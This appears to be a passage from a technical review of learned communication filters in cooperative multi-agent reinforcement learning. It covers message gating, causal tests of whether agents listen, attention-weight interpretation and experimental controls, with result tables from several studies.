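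The 30 per cent rule rests on six maps and differences of at most 1.2 points at the end of training, and other results contradict it. In the recorded-data tests by Guan and colleagues, full sharing helped greatly on the map with one flying observer and ten ground units, which have very different roles. Sharing also helped in the modified 15x15 foraging game of Santos and colleagues, where the views of two agents at random positions overlap by at most about a tenth, though the agents have to meet at each item. The benefit of sharing depends on whether a teammate sees something the receiver needs to choose its next action, and overlap is only a rough guide to that.

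### What a learned filter cures and what it adds

The results of TarMAC and MASIA on the foraging recordings suggest that a learned filter is best suited to the harm from too many inputs. A filter can also help when roles differ, because it can weight each teammate separately, unlike a plain average. Softmax weights do this less well in large teams, where many irrelevant teammates dilute the useful one. A filter protects only partially against noisy updates, because it can block random messages that don't matter but can't remove the noise in useful ones. It cannot separate identical agents, and a filter that pools everyone's observations can make them more alike.

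Filters can also cause a problem by closing before the agents have learned to use what they block. SMPE²'s gates could collapse to zero in this way. For messages, the risk is greatest when agents are penalized for sending them. *Minimizing Communication while Maximizing Performance in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Vijay, Majumdar and colleagues, 2021) describes agents that stop communicating before they have learned to construct meaningful messages.

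Their remedy is to apply the penalty in only half of the training episodes. The agents get a yes-or-no input showing whether the penalty applies, so they can keep their gates open when it doesn't and learn what to send. In one test, an agent had to tell four teammates which of 20 actions was rewarded. Without a gate or a penalty, it sent 76 messages per episode. With the penalty and a gate trained by REINFORCE, it sent 6.5, and the teammates' return fell only from 17.9 to 17.1 out of a possible 20.

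A version with Gumbel-softmax gates cut too many messages. It sent 3.4 on average, fewer than the four needed to inform every teammate once, so the agent must have stayed silent in some episodes. The teammates' return fell to 12.7.

Gates can be unstable even without a penalty. *When to Communicate* reports erratic communication during training when IC3Net learns its gate from rewards alone. *Interpretable Learned Emergent Communication for Human-Agent Teams* (2022) describes a curriculum that keeps every gate open until the team reaches a set success level, then lets the agents learn when to send.

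Zuo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MUTE*, take this idea further and remove messages only after the team has learned to use them. Their method has three stages:

1. The team trains for 2 million steps with free communication.
2. For 0.5 million steps, a network learns to estimate the value of each message. The target is the team's estimated return with the actions it chose, minus the estimated return with the actions that the receivers would have chosen without the message.
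3. For 1.5 million steps, a penalty shrinks messages whose estimated value is low, while an anchoring loss keeps each agent's action values close to those from the first stage.

The table compares this with teams trained for the same total time. It gives win rates in per cent, with the share of messages sent in brackets.

| Task | Free messages | Penalty from the start | Penalty and gate from the start | MUTE |
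|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1o_10b_vs_1r | 87 (97) | 44 (9) | 67 (26) | 77 (6) |
| 1o_2r_vs_4r | 86 (98) | 79 (41) | 83 (34) | 81 (23) |
| Hallway | 100 (100) | 100 (56) | 100 (43) | 97 (2) |

The early penalty seriously hurt performance on only one of the three tasks, the map where ten ground units depend on one observer. On that map, MUTE sent the fewest messages and kept most of the win rate, but its win rate was still ten points lower than with free communication.

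Without the anchoring loss, the win rate on the map MMM2 fell from about 95 per cent to below 30 as soon as the penalty began. Randomly choosing which messages to shrink also did much worse than choosing them by their estimated values.

Those values depend on the return, which also guards against favouring misleading messages. Zuo and colleagues point out that some methods favour messages that strongly influence the receiver's action, and a misleading message can do that too. If B would have gone to the correct side on its own and a bad message sends it to the wrong one, the message scores highly on influence, but MUTE's estimate should be negative.

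The estimate handles duplicates poorly. If two teammates send the same useful report, removing only one of them changes nothing, so both get a value near 0 and the penalty shrinks both. Once one report disappears, the anchoring loss has to stop the other from disappearing as well. Zuo and colleagues argue that training then keeps exactly one, but they acknowledge that the estimates may miss more complex interactions among messages.

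## Testing whether agents use what the filter lets through

Zuo and colleagues report that their StarCraft teams stayed near-optimal without 80 to 90 per cent of their messages, so the teams had been letting through many messages they did not need. An open gate or a high attention weight shows only that information reached an agent's network. Finding out whether it changed the agent's actions requires a different test.

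### Sending information and acting on it

Lowe, Foerster and colleagues distinguish two parts of communication in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (2019). Positive signalling means that an agent's messages depend statistically on what it observes or does. Positive listening means that at least one message makes the receiver behave differently than an empty message would.

Pairs of agents learned to play one-round games with random payoffs. Both agents saw both sets of payoffs, exchanged messages and then acted at the same time. Speaker consistency measures signalling as the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action. The table shows the results for games with two, four and eight actions.

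| Training | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Receivers get random messages instead | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Message output never trained | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| Separate network for messages | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

The messages predicted the sender's action just as well when no receiver saw them, and the rewards were almost the same. In the smallest game, the agents earned 1.43 with real messages and 1.42 with random ones.

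The messages varied with the sender's actions because the network computed both from the same hidden layers. These layers learn to separate situations that call for different actions, so even an untrained message output tends to produce different messages for different actions. TarMAC also computes an agent's message and action from one memory, so a link between its messages and the sender's situation does not prove that teammates use the messages.

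The size of the network's weights was also misleading. In the first layer, the weights on incoming messages were about as large as those on the payoffs, although the messages had almost no effect. The agents had little reason to listen, because the payoff tables alone predicted the other agent's action about as well as the tables and message together. The agents also had partly conflicting goals, so the experiment doesn't show how often cooperative teams ignore messages.

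### Changing one message and holding the rest fixed

An intervention can test for listening directly. The experimenter takes a situation from a trained team's play, replaces teammate $i$'s message $m_i$ with another message $m_i'$, and leaves receiver $j$'s history and all other messages unchanged. The effect on $j$'s action probabilities is

$$\Delta_{ij}=\tfrac12\sum_a\big|\pi_j(a\mid h_j,m_i,m_{-i})-\pi_j(a\mid h_j,m_i',m_{-i})\big|,$$

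where $m_{-i}$ stands for the other teammates' messages. It is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if the receiver switches completely to other actions.

In the food example, suppose B has three teammates, and each sends two numbers. The first represents a lamp and the second represents the food's side, with 1 for right and −1 for left.

| Teammate | Attention weight | Message |
|---|---|---|
| C | 0.8 | (1, 0): the lamp is on |
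| A | 0.1 | (0, 1): the food is on the right |
| D | 0.1 | (0, 0): nothing to report |

The weighted sum is (0.8, 0.1). Suppose B's network has learned to ignore the first number and to go right with probability $\sigma(50x_2)$, where $x_2$ is the second number in the sum and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. B then goes right with probability $\sigma(5)\approx 0.993$.

If C reports that the lamp is off, the sum changes to (−0.8, 0.1), but B's probability stays at 0.993, so C's message has no effect despite its weight of 0.8. If A reports "left" instead, the sum changes to (0.8, −0.1) and the probability falls to 0.007, so A's message has an effect of 0.987 despite its weight of 0.1.

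Redundant messages can hide an effect in this test too. If D also reports that the food is on the right, deleting either report alone leaves B's probability at 0.993, while deleting both lowers it to 0.5. The test should therefore also alter messages in groups.

Changing a message can also change the weights, because attention computes them partly from what the sender has seen. To test the filter itself, an experimenter has to override a weight and leave the messages unchanged. In the original example, setting A's weight to 0 leaves B's weight at 0.5.

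Lowe and colleagues condense the effect of all possible messages into one score, the causal influence of communication:

$$\mathbb E_{o}\Big[\sum_m p(m)\sum_a\pi(a\mid o,m)\,\log\frac{\pi(a\mid o,m)}{\sum_{m'}p(m')\,\pi(a\mid o,m')}\Big],$$

where $p(m)$ is the probability that the sender sends $m$ and $o$ is the receiver's observation. By this formula, a message without effect scores 0. The scores in the paper have a floor of 1.386 for games with four possible messages, which is $\ln 4$, so only the excess over the floor counts. The agents averaged 1.408 with two actions. With eight actions, 99.9 per cent of games were within 2 per cent of the floor.

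The score compares messages within one situation because averaging across situations can hide their effect. Suppose one agent always announces its next action truthfully, and the other always chooses the best response. With random payoffs, the best response to the same announcement varies from game to game. Averaged over many games, the announcements look unrelated to the responses, even though the announcement may determine the response in each game.

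The replacement message should also be one that could plausibly occur in that situation, or the network may react to how unusual it is. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) reports a test that included this check, in a task designed for the purpose. Replacing the message while holding the receiver's state fixed changed the probability of the receiver's action by 0.998 on average.

The test has to match where the filter acts. For attention in a critic, it should measure the change in the estimated return. Kontogiannis and colleagues show SMPE²'s gate values for one foraging state, but the gates act only in training, so altering them afterwards does nothing. An experimenter can instead alter the belief that reaches the actor. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) adapts the measures of signalling, listening and causal influence to language-model agents that exchange internal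 representations.

### Predicted and learned routing among three roles

Researchers can also compare attention weights with what a designer would expect. *Learned Coordination Conventions in Cooperative MARL* (Hong, 2026) does this for three StarCraft units fighting three enemies: a Strike unit that deals damage from a distance, a Vanguard that holds the front line, and a Support unit. Each agent's query contains its own role label, and each key contains a teammate's, so a weight can depend directly on the pair of roles.

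The five conditions varied the network and the role labels. Hong trained each five times with MAPPO, for 2 million steps each time. Most conditions had a separate policy for each role.

| Condition | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Full attention: teammates' encodings attend to one another, then the agent attends to them | 79.4 ± 3.3 |
| Only the agent's attention to its teammates | 65.6 ± 10.4 |
| Plain network with role labels | 48.0 ± 15.5 |
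| Full attention without role labels, one policy for all roles | 65.4 ± 8.7 |
| Plain network without role labels | 46.4 ± 4.9 |

Full attention had a win rate 31 percentage points higher than the plain network with the same labels. Part of this gap may come from the input format. The observation contains padding for absent teammates, and attention skips this padding while a plain network has to process it. Filling the padding with noise instead of zeros raised the plain network's win rate by up to 10.7 points, about a third of the gap.

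The next table gives the average attention weights under full attention. Each row adds up to 1, and equal attention would give 0.5 everywhere.

| Agent | To Strike | To Vanguard | To Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike | – | 0.473 | 0.527 |
| Vanguard | 0.565 | – | 0.435 |
| Support | 0.633 | 0.367 | – |

Hong derived four predictions from the roles and reports that three held and one ended in a tie:

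- Strike should attend more to Support than to Vanguard. It did in four of five runs, but the average weight of 0.527 is less than one standard error above 0.5. If the preference were random, four or more runs out of five would agree with the prediction 19 per cent of the time.
- The weights should be at least twice as uneven as the plain network's sensitivity to its teammates' roles. Hong reports standard deviations of 0.246 and 0.055.
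- Vanguard's weights should change most when the team's formation changes. Support's changed by 0.074 and Vanguard's by 0.066, which Hong counts as a tie.
- Removing the role labels should cost more than 5 points. It cost 14, but this condition also merged the three policies into one, so the labels may account for only part of the loss.

The second result is weaker than it looks. The reported 0.246 matches the standard deviation of all nine entries in the table when the three empty ones count as 0. Equal attention would give 0.236 by the same calculation. Without the empty entries, the figure is 0.087. If the plain network's 0.055 already leaves them out, the ratio is 1.6, below the threshold of 2. Attention in single runs may be more uneven than this average, since the Vanguard and Support rows vary by about 0.2 between runs.

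The learned routing was also unstable, and the roles evidently did not determine a single pattern. An earlier analysis with three runs found that Strike preferred Vanguard, but two more runs reversed that finding. Without attention among the teammates' encodings, Strike gave Vanguard a weight of 0.751, the opposite of the prediction.

Hong also set each teammate's features to zero and measured the KL divergence between the agent's action probabilities before and after. The effects and the attention weights had a correlation of 0.976 after rescaling each agent's row to the same total, and 0.655 without rescaling. The weights were therefore a good guide to which teammate mattered more to a given agent, but a weaker guide to how much any teammate mattered. With nine units a side, the largest effect was a divergence of about 0.08, which limits the shift in the probability of any action to 0.2.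 Hong accordingly describes the weights as patterns and does not claim that they explain behaviour.

### Attention maps that shift during a battle

*STAIRS-Former* (Jeon, Cho and Sung, 2026) plots attention weights at successive steps of a battle with three marines on each side. The agents learn from recorded play and send no messages. Each agent attends to the units it observes and to two summaries of its history, one updated every step and the other every three steps.

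At the start, all three agents attended mostly to themselves. By step 4, the two agents that had met enemies attended to them. At step 8, agents 1 and 2 also attended to agent 0, which had lost much of its health. Agent 0 retreated at step 9 and gave more weight to its history. By step 21, agent 1 was dead and the other two attended to the same enemy and fired at it. Under HiSSD, an earlier method with a basic one-layer transformer, the attention weights stayed nearly uniform throughout.

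Jeon and colleagues interpret the shifts in attention as tactics. In their reading, for example, agents 1 and 2 attended to agent 0 to protect it. The timing fits, but the same shifts could occur if the network were merely responding to a change in an ally's health. One could test the interpretation by replacing the ally's health at step 8 with its full value and checking whether agents 1 and 2 still chose the same actions.

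Their results also show that sharp weights are not necessary for winning. On this three-marine map, both methods won 99.4 per cent of battles after training on expert recordings. After training on recordings of mediocre play, STAIRS-Former won 84.4 per cent and HiSSD 65.0. Across all three groups of StarCraft tasks, STAIRS-Former averaged 67.4 per cent and HiSSD 57.2. The two methods also differ in memory, depth and training, so this lead does not show how much selective weights help. Removing STAIRS-Former's module meant to focus attention on the relevant units lowered its average to 63.1 per cent. This is better evidence that the module helps, although removing it also makes the network shallower.

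An agent can still use its inputs when the weights are uniform, because the average of those inputs can contain what the agent needs, as the equal-weight version of MAAC showed in Treasure Collection.

### Four diagnostics for the tasks themselves

Even a good filter cannot show a benefit in a task that agents can solve without the information the filter lets through. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, tested 37 scenarios from popular benchmarks for this problem. They trained IPPO and MAPPO with and without memory, ten times each, and asked four questions about the trained agents. Below, $I(X;Y\mid Z)$ is the information that $X$ adds about $Y$ once $Z$ is known.

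- Does memory help? Recurrent agents must earn significantly higher returns than memoryless ones in paired runs. Their memory must also help to predict their actions beyond the current observation, so that $I(h_i;a_i\mid o_i)$ is above a baseline.
- Does a teammate's information help to predict an agent's action? The measure is $I(h_i;a_j\mid h_j)$, where $h_i$ and $h_j$ are the two agents' histories.
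- Do agents coordinate within a step? The measure is $I(a_i;a_j\mid o_i,o_j)$, the dependence between simultaneous actions that the current observations leave unexplained.
- Do agents influence one another over time? The measure averages $I(h_i^{t-1};a_j^t\mid h_j^{t-1})$ over the episode, so it uses only what happened before agent $j$'s current step.

To set the baseline, they shuffled each agent's actions within every episode and recomputed the measures. The table shows how many scenarios passed. SMAX is a fast version of the StarCraft battles, and in MaBrax several agents control parts of one robot's body.

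| Benchmark | Scenarios | Memory helps | Teammate's information | Within a step | Over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle games | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| SMAX, original maps | 9 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| SMAX, SMACv2-style maps | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| MaBrax | 5 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Hanabi | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Overcooked V1 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Overcooked V2 | 11 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 11 |
| All | 37 | 16 | 26 | 24 | 30 |

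The memory column is the most reliable because it is based on returns and a significance test. Agents' memories helped to predict their actions in all 37 scenarios, but memory raised the return in only 16. Hanabi players must infer their own cards, so the lack of a gain there probably reflects what these algorithms learned more than what the game allows.

The other three columns need to be read with caution. A measure passed if it exceeded the average of the shuffled baseline in at least one training set-up. A measure that only fluctuated around that average would pass in each set-up about half the time, and in at least one of four independent set-ups 94 per cent of the time, so a failure is stronger evidence than a pass.

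A further problem with the measure of a teammate's information is that its exact value is always 0. Each agent's network computes its action probabilities from the agent's own history, including any messages in it, so once that history is known, a teammate's history gives no further information about the action. Positive estimates must come from the approximations, which replace the history with the network's memory or a short window and use estimators with known biases. A teammate's history may then supply information from the agent's own history that the approximation left out. This may explain why positive results rose from one of five scenarios in Overcooked V1, where agents see everything, to nine of eleven in V2, where they don't. Tessera and colleagues present that rise as validation of the measure.

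The 37 scenarios include neither level-based foraging nor the warehouse. For foraging, the closest evidence is Santos and colleagues' comparison of full sharing with no sharing. The memory test would be easy to add for both games, since it needs only a second set of runs with memoryless agents.

### Agents that learned without observations

*Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2025) had earlier shown how far a team can get without using any information. In its Prediction Game, four agents each choose an action and predict the others' actions, and the team's reward is the accuracy of the predictions. Each agent normally observes the previous actions of two neighbours, but "blind" agents observe nothing, not even their own past actions.

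After training, the experimenters replaced two of the four agents with partners that repeat fixed cycles of actions. The table shows average returns over ten runs.

| Agents | Original team | Two partners replaced |
|---|---|---|
| With memory | 9.97 | 4.80 |
| Without memory | 9.59 | 4.04 |
| With memory, blind | 8.94 | 4.57 |
| Without memory, blind | 9.23 | 4.62 |

A blind agent without memory gets the same input at every step, so it can only learn a fixed set of action probabilities. It still earned 93 per cent of the best return, because agents that always choose the same action are easy to predict. The sighted agents' returns also fell by half or more when their partners changed, which suggests that they too had relied on a convention and made little use of what they saw.

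The experimenters trained new teams with the fixed partners from the start, and each partner began its cycle at a random point. Agents with memory learned to recognise the cycles, agents without memory did worse, and blind agents failed. The networks could therefore use their observations when the task required it.

The Prediction Game is an extreme case because it rewards predictability, but blind agents also achieved non-trivial returns on several MaBrax robots. In tasks like these, an attention map could show high weights on a teammate whose messages nobody needs. Blind agents can't succeed reliably in the food example, because the food's side is random on every try. They should also do badly in foraging, which places food at random, and in the warehouse, which requests random shelves. Even in these tasks, though, agents might need only their own information and not their teammates'.

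### Controls for a filter experiment

Comparing a filter with an older algorithm leaves several possible explanations for any difference in performance. The following conditions distinguish between them if all have the same training budget and are tuned with equal care.

| Condition | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Same algorithm, trained from the start without teammates' information | Does the information help? |
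| Full sharing without a filter | Does the filter add anything to sharing? |
| Equal weights for all teammates, same network size | Do the learned weights matter, or only the compression? |
| Random messages throughout training | Does the content matter, or only the larger network? |
| Altered messages after training | Do the trained agents act on the content? |
| Blind agents | Does the task require observations? |

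Removing a trained team's messages cannot replace training a team without them. Lowe and colleagues warn that a network may fail on an unfamiliar input, such as a message of zeros, even if the real messages contained nothing useful. *Reward-Independent Messaging for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) replaced trained agents' messages with zeros in one test and random values in another, and performance dropped significantly in both. The drop with random values is better evidence that the agents use the messages, because random values at least resemble the messages the agents saw in training.

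Shuffling messages among agents preserves their format even more closely. *Decentralized Master-Mind* (2026) used this test on agents that find paths without colliding, and performance fell sharply in large teams. The paper notes that such tests show what a trained policy relies on, and that a team retrained without the messages might do better.

A teammate's information can change an agent's action for the worse, so the experiment should record the return as well as the change in action probabilities. In foraging, it could also count how often a teammate's report changed an agent's direction and the agent then helped to load the food. Cardei and colleagues recommend dividing such counts by the number of opportunities where possible, so that differences in activity or episode length do not distort the comparison.

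Finally, the number of runs limits what these comparisons can show. If returns vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.15, as they did for Hong's plain network, five runs per condition give a standard error of 0.095 on the difference. That is about as large as the gains of 0.09 to 0.13 that Santos and colleagues found for full sharing in foraging. Twenty runs per condition would halve the standard error.
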